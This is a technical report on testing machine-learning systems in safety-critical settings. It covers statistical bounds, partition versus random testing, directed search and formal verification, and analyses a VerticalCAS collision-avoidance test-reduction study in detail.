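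| Reduction | What to run | Warning | Step to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameter | Existing tests again, with the parameter at other values | A pass becomes a failure, or the safety margin changes by more than it does between identical runs | Choice of parameters |
| Group | Every original condition in the group, with the same settings for everything else | Two conditions in one group give different outcomes | Grouping |
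| Removed combinations | Random samples and a directed search | A failure in a combination removed as harmless, or an "impossible" combination that occurs | Constraints |
| Bins | Extra tests in and around cells with failures or small margins | A pass and a failure in the same cell | Bin edges |
| Limited interaction strength | Random complete combinations that the suite does not contain | A failure that needs more parameters together than the suite covers | Choice of t |

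A team that revises an early step usually has to repeat later ones. For example, if it starts varying the road's sideways slope again, it has to recalculate any exclusion based on tyre grip on a flat road.

### Varying a fixed parameter again

The check that takes the least effort reuses tests that have already passed. The team changes only the fixed parameter, first to each end of its range and then to random values in between, and compares each result with the original. A single new failure is enough reason to reconsider fixing that parameter. Total sensitivity indices use the same kind of paired runs but average the differences.

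In the earlier example, the system failed only when parameter A was in a particular 5% of its range and B was in a particular 10%. Suppose the team fixed B at a harmless value. If it repeats randomly chosen tests with random values of B, one in 200 will fail, and it needs 598 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it repeats only tests in which A is in its bad range, one in ten will fail and 29 tests are enough. The team doesn't know the bad range, but it can sensibly start with the tests that had the smallest safety margins. It should also repeat some randomly chosen tests, in case the failure isn't linked to small margins.

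A failure may occur only when two parameters both take harmful values. If the team fixed both at harmless values, varying them one at a time would never cause that failure, so some of the repeated tests have to vary all the fixed parameters at once.

### Splitting a group

To check a group, the team temporarily splits it back into its original conditions. In the precipitation example, level 2 contained heavy rain, moderate sleet, moderate hail and light snow. The team picks 100 combinations of the other parameters and tests all four kinds of weather with each, which takes 400 tests.

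It then has to compare the outcomes setting by setting. If the system fails at five of 100 settings in heavy rain and at five different ones in light snow, both conditions have a failure rate of 5%, and comparing averages would support merging them. But the outcomes differ at ten settings, so neither condition can stand in for the other.

The same check works for other kinds of grouping. To check closing speed, the team runs pairs of tests with the same closing speed but different original speeds. To check compressed scenarios, it runs each recorded scenario alongside its compressed version, including the recordings that compress worst.

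### Sampling the removed combinations

A team can check the combinations it removed as unlikely or harmless by drawing some at random and testing them. It can't sample combinations it removed as physically impossible, so it checks those exclusions by trying to produce the combinations.

The 3/n rule used earlier for conditions missing from the records also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when n independent tests all pass. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

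p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed as 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If one of 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. But if the combinations tested were removed as harmless, a single failure disproves the reason for removing them.

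The bound applies only to the distribution from which the team drew its tests. Suppose 1% of the removed combinations have both ice and dense fog, and the system fails 5% of tests in those combinations and none in the others. If the team draws 3,000 removed combinations with equal probability, about 30 will have ice and fog, and there is a 22% chance that all the tests pass. The bound of 0.1% would then be correct for that distribution, since the true failure rate is 0.05%. But if ice and fog account for 30% of the time that vehicles spend in the removed combinations, the failure rate across those combinations in operation is 1.5%.

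The best remedy is to sample test conditions in proportion to how often they occur in operation. If the team can't do that, it can multiply the bound by the largest ratio of any combination's frequency in operation to its frequency in the sample. Here that ratio is 30, which gives a weak but valid bound of 3%.

The tests also need to be independent. If 3,000 tests use only 30 road layouts, and a failure depends on the layout, the team effectively has closer to 30 tests. It also has to restart the count after a repair, because the earlier passes came from a different version of the system.

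The estimate of accepted risk uses this bound. If the removed combinations make up at most 1% of operation and fail at most 0.1% of the time, they add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. If each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

The 3/n rule also assumes the team chose n in advance. Teams often look at the results as they arrive and decide whether to continue, which can make an ordinary bound too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a bound that is updated after each test and is valid whenever testing stops. It is an upper bound on the probability that the next input will cause a failure of a kind not yet seen, and testing can end once the bound is below a chosen threshold. In the simplest version, the inputs must be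 independent draws from one distribution. A low bound doesn't mean the system rarely fails, because a known failure could still occur in 2% of runs.

A failure log might also record two collisions but not which of two failure modes caused each. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates the confidence in the system for every possible split between the modes (in this example, 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0) and uses the lowest.

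### Refining bins near poor results

The earlier splitting procedure can also check a finished grid. The team runs several random tests in each half of every cell where a test failed or came close to failing, then does the same in neighbouring cells. In a grid of ten parameters, an interior cell has 20 neighbours that differ in only one parameter, but 59,048 if diagonal neighbours count, so the team can usually test only the 20. If the failures continue up to the edge of a removed region, the team should also reconsider the constraint that removed it.

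Cells with comfortable results also need some extra tests. If the system fails in 1% of a cell, a single random test has a 1% chance of finding the failure, and the team needs 299 tests for a 95% chance, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Doing this in all 9.8 million cells of the ten-parameter grid would take 2.9 billion tests.

### Partition testing and random testing

Software researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name partition testing, in which testers divide possible inputs into classes and test each class. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if every input in it produces the same outcome, which is the condition for a safe bin. Testers can't generally confirm that every class is homogeneous without proving the program correct, which would make the tests unnecessary.

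Their simulations compared partition testing with the same number of tests drawn at random from all the inputs. In one case with 25 classes and one test in each, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. An earlier study by Duran and Ntafos found that 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. In the simulations, partition testing had a larger advantage when random inputs seldom reached the classes that failed most. In one such case it found a failure 71% of the time, against 48% for random testing. Making the classes more homogeneous helped surprisingly little.

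Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing is better at finding failures only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. That supports using narrower bins in critical parts of an ODD, if criticality is measured correctly. They also distinguish looking for failures, which calls for unusual inputs, from gaining confidence, which calls for tests that resemble normal use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, similarly distinguish testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability.

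Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the same comparison mathematically. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, set out the formulas. If θ is the overall failure rate, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If class i has failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, partition testing finds at least one with probability

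1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

Suppose one region contains 90% of the inputs, another contains 10%, and the overall failure rate is 1.8%. All the failures are in one of the two regions, but the team doesn't know which. The table shows its chance of finding a failure with 20 tests:

| How the team divides the tests | Failures in 2% of the large region | Failures in 18% of the small region |
|---|---|---|
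| At random over all inputs | 30% | 30% |
| Ten in each region | 18% | 86% |
| 18 in the large region, two in the small | 30% | 33% |

Dividing the tests equally between regions is much better than random testing if the failures are in the small region, but worse if they are in the large one. Dividing them in proportion to size, which Chen and colleagues call proportional sampling, is never worse than random testing. *PSALM* (2025), which extends the method, notes that proportional sampling requires testers to know the relative sizes of the regions. For a grid of numerical parameters, the team can calculate these sizes from the bin widths.

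Equal bins with one test each meet this condition. If a team runs one random test in each of 1,000 equal bins and all pass, it can claim with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below about 0.3%, just as if it had drawn all the tests at random from the whole domain. But each bin has been tested only once, so at the same confidence the upper bound on its own failure rate is 95%, which is too weak to be useful. For example, if the system fails in half of one bin, the suite has a 50% chance of missing it.

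Later work has mostly supported these results. *STADS* (2018) reports that empirical studies confirmed Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion. Gutjahr (1999) is somewhat more favourable to partition testing than the earlier comparisons, which treated failure rates as known. Failure rates are always uncertain before testing, and this uncertainty improves partition testing's performance relative to random testing.

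### Faults that do not cause a failed test

Even a test at a point where the system makes a mistake may pass. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, list three things that must happen before a software fault becomes visible:

1. The input makes the program execute the faulty code.
2. The fault produces an incorrect internal value.
3. The incorrect value changes the output.

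Stefani and colleagues point out that covering a bin satisfies only the first condition. For example, a camera system might place a pedestrian two metres too far away, and the test could still pass because the car is slow enough to stop in time. At a higher speed in the same bin, the same error could cause a collision.

*PIE* (Voas, 1992) introduces a method for estimating the probability of each condition. To estimate the first, the method counts how often test inputs reach a particular piece of code. It then alters that code and counts how often the internal values change. Finally, it changes an internal value directly and counts how often the output changes. In Voas and Miller's illustrations, altered code changes the internal values 345 times in 1,000, and a changed value affects the output three times in ten. If one test in five also reaches the code, the chance that one test reveals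 a fault in that code is roughly 0.2 × 0.345 × 0.3, or about 2%. The team would need about 145 tests for a 95% chance of noticing the fault.

This chance determines how much a series of passed tests should lower the estimated probability of a fault. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines testability as the probability that a program fails under test if it contains a fault. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance of a fault in a certain cell, then run 299 tests there without a failure. The probability of a fault drops to about 5% if the fault would make 1% of tests fail, but only to 43% if it would make 0.1% fail.

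Voas and Miller also warn that functions with many possible inputs and few possible outputs tend to hide faults. A neural network that turns a whole camera image into "brake" or "don't brake" is an extreme case. They recommend exposing more of a module's internal state. For a driving system, the team could record the estimated distance to each obstacle and the network's score for each action, and treat a large error in either as a warning even when the vehicle stops in time.

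### Directed search

Random tests are inefficient when failures are rare. A directed search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one:

1. Choose a safety margin to minimise, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles.
2. Run some tests at random over the region.
3. Choose new tests near those with the smallest margins, and a few in places that the search has not tried.
4. Repeat until a test fails or the budget runs out, then start again from different points.

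As in sensitivity analysis, the margin helps the search only if it shrinks as a failure approaches. Otherwise the search is no better than random testing. EASA suggests that developers could use optimisation algorithms to search, as an adversary would, for inputs that make the model fail, and then retrain the model on those inputs. After retraining, those inputs are no longer independent test data, so the team needs to run a new search.

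Some failures depend on a sequence of events, which a search over starting conditions can miss. Adaptive stress testing looks for these failures by letting a learning algorithm choose a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft, at every step of a simulation. The algorithm gets a higher score for causing or coming close to a failure, and for using disturbances that are likely to occur. The method measures the likelihood of a sequence by adding the log probabilities of its disturbances.

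Suppose one sequence leads to a collision through three independent sensor errors, each with a probability of one in ten. Another needs a single error with a probability of one in 10,000. The first has a probability of one in 1,000 and a log-likelihood of −6.9, compared with −9.2 for the second, so the search ranks it higher even though it involves more errors. This helps find plausible failures first, but the ranking depends on how accurate the team's probabilities are.

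A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because its tests are not a random sample and the 3/n rule does not apply. One way to calibrate the search is to plant artificial failures in the simulator and count how many it finds. If it finds only 12 of 20, then finding no real failures is weak evidence that none exist. Finding all 20 is encouraging, but only for failures that resemble the planted ones.

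Finding a failure doesn't show how often it will occur. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a terrain warning that sounds too late at one combination of altitude, descent rate and distance to the ground. The fault is certain, but the certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft encounter that combination. One failure in a region that the reduction removed is enough to reconsider the exclusion, and the failure rate helps to decide how urgently the system needs a repair.

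### Formal analysis

Formal analysis tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, including all the points between tests. A simple method calculates the range of values that each part of a network can produce. Consider a very small network with one input x and the output

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The engineer wants to prove that f(x) is never negative when x is between 0 and 2. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the calculated range is −1 to 2. This range includes negative values, so it doesn't prove the property. It doesn't disprove it either, because the −1 comes from using x = 0 in the first term and x = 2 in the second, and x can't have both values at once.

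Splitting the input range solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is zero, so f(x) is between 0 and 1. For x between 1 and 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so f(x) is at least 0. This proves the property for the whole range. The method becomes computationally demanding for large networks because they may need enormous numbers of splits.

A proof covers only the stated property and the mathematical model the engineer analysed. For example, a proof that a network always advises braking when the measured distance is below 30 metres does not cover the case where a sensor measures 40 metres but the true distance is 25.

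*IPC Project ForMuLA* (EASA and Collins Aerospace, 2023) applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. It produced evidence about the network's stability and robustness, but found that the tools need further development to handle models with many inputs. EASA's 2024 concept paper describes formal methods as promising but apparently limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions around particular inputs. Networks with few inputs are much easier to analyse, and the collision-avoidance example later in this report includes reachability results for such networks.

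### Comparing clean results

| Method | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| n random tests | A 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, for the sampled distribution | Failures below that rate, and failures under other distributions |
| One random test in each bin | The system passed at least once in every bin | The failure rate in any particular bin |
| Directed search, including adaptive stress testing | This search did not find a failure within its budget | Whether failures exist and how common they are |
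| Formal proof | The property holds at every point in the analysed region | Other properties, other regions and errors in the model |

Proof and sampling work best together. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, proves what it can about a program and samples the rest. In their example, a safety monitor always gives the correct answer for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of operation. At 50 and above, a possible fault depends on a condition that the solver can't analyse. Ordinary sampling would reach this region only about once in 175 tests. DiSE proves the monitor correct for inputs below 50, then takes all its samples from the rest.

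The uncertainty in the final estimate comes from sampling and from regions that DiSE has neither proved nor sampled enough. DiSE takes whichever step reduces the total uncertainty most for the computation it requires. On programs with rare failures concentrated in a few regions, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same precision.

A team could use the same approach for the removed part of an ODD, by proving that most of it is safe and sampling the remainder. But the team could not simply apply DiSE to a camera-based driving system. The tool handles only deterministic programs with whole-number inputs, and it assumes that the inputs are independent, but road surface conditions depend on rain.

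### Image differences that no parameter records

All the checks so far vary listed parameters, but a camera image also depends on many things that no parameter describes. EASA warns in its guidance on whether data are representative that considering only operating parameters and simple features such as brightness "might be too shallow" for images. Its example is backgrounds, which nobody could list completely.

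Suppose one cell of a grid fixes the fog, light, speed and distance to a pedestrian. A simulator can still show that pedestrian in 20 kinds of clothing, in ten poses and against 50 backgrounds, giving 10,000 different images. If the detector misses a grey coat against five grey walls in every pose, it fails on 50 of the images, or 0.5%. A test on one random image will almost certainly pass, and the team needs 598 random images for a 95% chance of finding the problem.

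The MLEAP Consortium sorts changes to an image into five levels (pixels, domain, objects, scene and scenario), which can help a team decide what to vary. For the pedestrian, these might be sensor noise, the style of the simulator's images, clothing, background and the order of events. If the team draws all of these at random within each cell, the 3/n rule applies, but only to the variety that the simulator can produce. For example, if the simulator has no grey walls, the team learns nothing about them from 3,000 tests without a failure.

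A second difficulty is that a neural network may not treat similar conditions similarly. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to make a decision. Stefani and colleagues note that nearby inputs can have very different representations, and inputs with different meanings can have almost the same one. The network may therefore behave inconsistently even within a narrow bin.

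To look for sudden changes, the team can increase fog density in 100 small steps, keeping the rest of the image fixed, and measure how far the representation moves at each step. If it usually moves by about 0.1 but once moves by 2.0, the team should split the bin there and run more tests on both sides. The jump only suggests a change in behaviour, since it may have no effect on later layers, and a small movement near a decision boundary can be more dangerous.

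### Coverage of learned features

Some methods measure coverage inside the network instead of in the ODD. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen level. Wiesbrock describes two refinements. One accounts for how strongly a neuron responds compared with those around it. The other adapts MC/DC, a coverage criterion from conventional software, to test how the network builds complex features from simple ones.

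Neuron coverage can easily reach 100%. In a layer of four neurons, one test might activate the first two and another the last two. Together they cover every neuron, but only two of the 16 possible patterns of active and inactive neurons. Some of the other patterns may never occur, so covering all 16 could be impossible. Wiesbrock concludes that such methods can point to systematic errors but do not show that the system is fit for its purpose. As with DeepCT's combinations of neuron states, a high score does not show which ODD conditions the team has tested.

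Parameter coverage has the opposite weakness. It can show that the team tested fog at night, but not whether the test images were varied enough. A team that uses only one of the two measures will miss gaps that the other could reveal.

Another option is to compare test images with images from operation. EASA describes a discriminator, a function that estimates how likely it is that a data set comes from the expected distribution. Checking the discriminator doesn't require labelled images, so it takes much less work than checking the detector itself. EASA also mentions entropy, a measure of how varied or complex the data are. Measuring it may reveal parts of a data set that have too few examples for their complexity.

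None of these methods measures completeness directly, so experts still need to analyse the results, as the MLEAP Consortium calls for. The consortium's experiments with learned representations of speech did not produce useful results, but it recommends using both the ODD and the trained model to assess data. The ODD specifies in advance what data the team needs, and the model's behaviour can then reveal biases that the team did not predict from the ODD.

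A team could collect the representations of test images and operational images, group similar ones, and look for groups that contain no test images. Someone then has to look at the images in those groups. If most of the images in a group show reflections in shop windows, reflections should become a new ODD parameter, and the team has to return to the first step of the reduction. If the images have nothing in common that anyone can name, the team can add images from that group to its random tests, but it can't claim to have covered the group as an ODD condition.

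## A worked example from aircraft collision avoidance

Stefani and colleagues tested their reduction method on VerticalCAS, an open-source system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system has only five variables, few enough for other researchers to have analysed it exhaustively. Their analysis provides an independent check on what the reduction left out.

### VerticalCAS

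VerticalCAS is a research model. According to *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), it is highly simplified and only loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the next collision avoidance system for commercial aircraft.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how it works. The aircraft that receives the advice is the ownship, and the other one is the intruder. The aim is to prevent a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. VerticalCAS uses five variables, and the reduction study gave them different ranges:

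| Variable | Range in VerticalCAS | Range in the reduction study | Bins in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship (h) | ±8,000 ft | ±1,500 ft | 100 |
| Vertical rate of the ownship | ±6,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | ±6,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time until horizontal separation is lost (τ) | 0–40 s | 0–60 s | 60 |
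| Previous advisory | 9 options | 9 options | 9 |

A positive h means the intruder is above. The variable τ represents the whole horizontal part of the encounter as the time left until only vertical separation can prevent a near-collision.

Once a second, VerticalCAS issues one of nine advisories. The designers assumed that the pilot would respond with an acceleration in a certain range until the aircraft reached the required vertical rate:

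| Advisory | Assumed acceleration (ft/s²) |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Up to 10.7 in either direction |
| Do not climb | 8.33–16.1 downward |
| Do not descend | 8.33–16.1 upward |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | 8.33–16.2 downward |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | 8.33–16.2 upward |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | 10.7–16.2 downward |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | 10.7–16.2 upward |
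| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | 10.7–16.2 downward |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | 10.7–16.2 upward |

If v is a vertical rate in feet per second and a is an acceleration, the altitude difference one second later is

h + (v_int + a_int/2) − (v_own + a_own/2)

The intruder's motion therefore counts exactly as much as the ownship's.

The advisories originally came from a large table. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the variables into 36.4 million states and calculated a score for each advisory in each state, with penalties for near-collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals of earlier advice. They then trained nine neural networks, one for each previous advisory, to imitate the table, which cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. The networks chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

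### From 55 million combinations to 76,416

The bins in the reduction study give a grid of 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues first reduced the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory to one bin each, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations, and then applied two constraints.

One constraint limits the altitude difference. The ownship's fastest vertical rate in the study is 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 feet per second, so in τ seconds it can change its altitude by at most 53.3τ feet. To end up within 100 feet of a level intruder, it has to start within 100 + 53.3τ feet of the intruder's altitude. The ODD also stops at 1,500 feet, so the limit is

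|h| ≤ min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) ft

Ten seconds before horizontal separation is lost, this limit removes altitude differences above 633 feet. At 26.25 seconds or more before the loss, it removes nothing, because it has reached 1,500 feet.

The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the ownship is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing.

| Step | Combinations | Share kept |
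|---|---|---|
| All bins | 55,296,000 | |
| One bin each for intruder's vertical rate and previous advisory | 192,000 | 0.35% |
| Altitude limit (our calculation) | 152,832 | 79.6% |
| Diverging encounters removed | 76,416 | 50% |

Readers can check the figure of 152,832 even if the study does not publish it. Keeping only the bins whose centres lie inside the altitude limit gives that number, and half of it is exactly the published total.

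Stefani and colleagues report a reduction of about 60%, but this covers only the two constraints, which cut the grid by a factor of 2.5. Fixing the two variables cut it by a factor of 288, so most of the total reduction depends on whether it was safe to fix them.

### Coverage before and after the constraints

For test data, the team pooled 1.97 million rows of simulations from four of its earlier papers. These rows cover only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%, with an average of about 305 rows in each. With the constraints applied, coverage was 2.62%.

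Coverage fell because the constraints removed a larger share of the covered combinations than of the uncovered ones. The remaining 2.62% coverage amounts to 2,001 combinations, so the constraints removed 4,454 of the 6,455 observed combinations, or 69%. By our calculation, the data cover 3.9% of the removed combinations, compared with 2.62% of those the study kept.

Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage, since nobody had designed the earlier simulations to fill the grid. The constraints still reduce the number of additional combinations that need tests for full coverage from 185,545 to 74,415.

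But the 4,454 observed combinations also show that much of the removed region is possible, because the simulated aircraft flew through it. The study can therefore justify excluding that part of the region only on the grounds that it is non-critical.

The removed region may contain so many rows because aircraft start to move apart when collision avoidance works, so encounters often end in diverging states. Those are also the states in which the system has to keep to its advice instead of reversing it.

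### The altitude limit assumes a level intruder

The altitude limit accounts for the vertical motion of only one aircraft, but both aircraft can climb or descend in the study's ODD. Suppose that with ten seconds left, the intruder is 1,000 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. Each covers 500 feet in that time, so they meet at the same altitude. The constraint removes this state because 1,000 feet is more than the 633-foot limit.

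If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the limit should be 100 + 106.7τ feet, which reaches 1,500 feet after 13 seconds instead of 26. By our calculation, this limit would keep about 90% of the combinations instead of 80%. Leaving out the intruder's vertical motion is an easy mistake once its vertical rate has a single bin, because the grid no longer shows that the intruder can move.

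Under the limit, the encounter also counts as over when τ reaches zero. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that the intruder might then be flying in the same direction and at the same speed as the ownship, so the two would have to stay vertically separated for longer. If they are 300 feet apart vertically at that moment and the ownship is climbing towards the intruder at 1,200 ft/min, they are within 100 feet of each other ten seconds later. The altitude limit removes that starting state too.

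A smaller problem is that a bin is dropped if its centre is outside the limit, even if it contains allowed points, as with the cornering speeds in an earlier section. Keeping every bin that contains allowed points would add 2,176 combinations before the second constraint, or 1,088 after it. That is about 1.4% of the reduced space, so restoring them would take very little extra testing.

### Aircraft that are moving apart can still collide

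An aircraft that is moving away from an intruder can turn back. Suppose the ownship is 200 feet below a level intruder and descending at 500 ft/min, or 8.33 feet per second. It then accelerates upward at 3 ft/s², the largest acceleration that Julian and Kochenderfer allow under "clear of conflict" in their basic safety analysis. After t seconds, its distance below the intruder is

200 + 8.33t − 1.5t²

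The ownship stops descending after 2.8 seconds, comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude after 11.4 seconds, and reaches that altitude after 14.7 seconds. Its climb rate is then about 2,140 ft/min, well inside the study's range. If horizontal separation is lost 15 seconds after the start, the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude.

The original design model allows a pilot who is clear of conflict to accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s², which would bring the ownship within 100 feet in about five seconds. A mistaken instruction to climb at 1,500 ft/min would do so in about six. Whether this state is dangerous therefore depends on the advice the system gives in it, and removing the state leaves that advice untested.

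Cases like this example are common. We calculate that the ownship could come within 100 feet of a level intruder by τ = 0 from roughly 58% of the descending states that the rule removes, if it accelerates upward at 3 ft/s² until it is climbing at 3,200 ft/min. The same holds, with the directions reversed, for an ownship that is above the intruder and climbing.

The problem is worse when the intruder is also climbing or descending. If the ownship is 200 feet below and descending at 500 ft/min while the intruder descends at 1,500 ft/min, the vertical gap closes at 1,000 ft/min. It shrinks to 100 feet in six seconds without either aircraft changing speed. The rule still classifies them as diverging because it uses only the ownship's vertical rate. If all vertical rates are equally common, the aircraft are converging in about a quarter of the states the rule removes.

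A more careful rule would keep a state whenever the ownship could still reach the intruder in time. For an ownship that is moving away at r feet per second from a level intruder, and that has not yet reached its maximum rate in the other direction, the condition for keeping the state is

|h| ≤ 100 − rτ + 1.5τ²

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 96 feet at τ = 5 and 313 feet at τ = 15. The team could remove the 200-foot case when five seconds are left but would have to keep it when 15 are left. We estimate that this would leave about 121,000 combinations instead of 76,416, and that a moving intruder would require more.

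### One bin for nine networks

The previous advisory looks like a minor variable because it doesn't describe where the aircraft are. Stefani and colleagues say they put it in a single bin because they wanted to check the advice for each encounter geometry, and the variable mainly keeps the advice consistent from one second to the next.

In VerticalCAS, the previous advisory determines which neural network calculates the next one. If the previous advisory was "do not climb", one network is used, and if it was "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", another is used, with different weights and possibly different mistakes. According to JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, a benchmark for verification software, the aircraft's dynamics also depend on the previous advisory, in addition to the encounter geometry.

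The team learns little about the other eight networks by testing one. But if the previous advisory has only one bin, a single row of data counts as covering a combination for all nine networks. Restoring the previous advisory's nine bins gives 9 × 76,416 = 687,744 combinations. If all 2,001 covered combinations came from the same network, coverage of this larger space would be 0.29%. It would be 2.62% if every network had been tested in all 2,001, so the true figure is between the two.

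The study does not report how its data divide between the networks. One of the four papers that supplied the data accompanies *pyCASX*, software from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that runs networks based on VerticalCAS in the flight simulator FlightGear. pyCASX reads aircraft positions and speeds from the simulator and evaluates whichever network the program specifies. An encounter normally begins with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, so the network for that advisory probably supplied many of the rows. The pooled file contains the VerticalCAS state variables, so the team should be able to count coverage for each network without running anything new.

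There is direct evidence that the networks differ in safety. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, began with a set of avoidance rules that earlier researchers had proved safe. They translated these rules into a condition on the networks' advice, then checked the condition for every input in a range, including all the points between grid values. The range covered altitude differences up to 8,000 feet and times from 6 to 40 seconds, with the intruder in level flight:

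| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
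| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

The number of regions is not a failure rate, because the regions differ in size and some may rarely occur. But a single bin for the previous advisory would hide the split between safe and unsafe networks. In one unsafe case, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The diverging rule would also have removed that state if the ownship was above the intruder and still climbing when the advice changed.

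Teuber and colleagues also let the intruder climb or descend, and found near-collisions even for the two networks that are safe against a level intruder. They did not search this case exhaustively, but one counterexample is enough to show that the intruder's vertical rate can change the outcome. So neither of the variables that the reduction study fixed can be ignored in general. The networks in the DLR data may differ from the ones Teuber and colleagues analysed, so a team using other networks would have to repeat the check.

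### Reachability analysis

Instead of testing sample states, reachability analysis works out every state that an encounter could lead to. Julian and Kochenderfer applied it to VerticalCAS with a level intruder, as follows:

1. Divide the altitude difference into 380 intervals, the ownship's vertical rate into 43 and τ into 40, which makes 653,600 cells. The altitude intervals are narrower where the aircraft are close together.
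2. For each cell and each network, use verification software to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the cell.
3. Mark all cells with the largest τ as reachable, since an encounter could begin in any of them.
4. From each marked cell, calculate all the positions and speeds possible one second later under each of those advisories, and mark every cell that overlaps with them.
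5. Also mark the cells at the largest altitude differences, because an intruder may appear late from far above or below.
6. Repeat until the marked cells include a near-collision at τ = 0, or until the set stops changing.

In one cell, the intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the network can advise a descent and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 ft/s², the altitude difference after one second is between 200 − 2 + 6.1 = 204.1 feet and 210 − 0 + 6.1 = 216.1 feet. The analysis marks every cell that overlaps this range as reachable. Because some points in those cells may not be reachable, the analysis can find a near-collision even when the real system is safe. If it finds none, none can occur under the stated assumptions.

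Step 2 took 52.5 million queries, roughly one for each combination of cell, network and possible advisory. The queries took 5.54 hours of processor time, but a team can finish sooner by running them in parallel.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the system avoids all near-collisions if the aircraft's motion stays within certain bounds. In the strictest version, the pilot accelerates at exactly the average rate for each advisory, or at up to 3 ft/s² when clear of conflict. The vertical separation at τ = 0 is then at least 390 feet. They then relaxed the bounds step by step. The proof still held when accelerations could differ by another 5 ft/s², although the minimum separation fell to 101 feet, but it failed at 6 ft/s². They also continued the analysis past τ = 0 until the reachable set stopped changing after 29 seconds, which covers an intruder that stays alongside.

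This result is consistent with the finding of six unsafe networks because the two analyses covered different networks and used different standards. Teuber and colleagues analysed larger networks, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons instead of five layers of 25. They also used a stricter standard, checking every state from which the proven rules could still prevent a collision, whereas the 2019 analysis covers only states that an encounter can reach while the pilot follows the networks' advice from the start. A system could meet the 2019 standard but fail the stricter one if it makes mistakes only in states that its own advice avoids. The aircraft could still end up in one of those states if, for example, an intruder suddenly changes altitude late in the encounter.

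Near-collisions became reachable when the analysis included a pilot reaction delay of up to three seconds, because the pilot might still be following any of the last three advisories. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, the system reverses its advice to "climb", and the pilot begins the descent advised earlier. The reversals can continue until the aircraft are too close. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the analysis then found no near-collisions.

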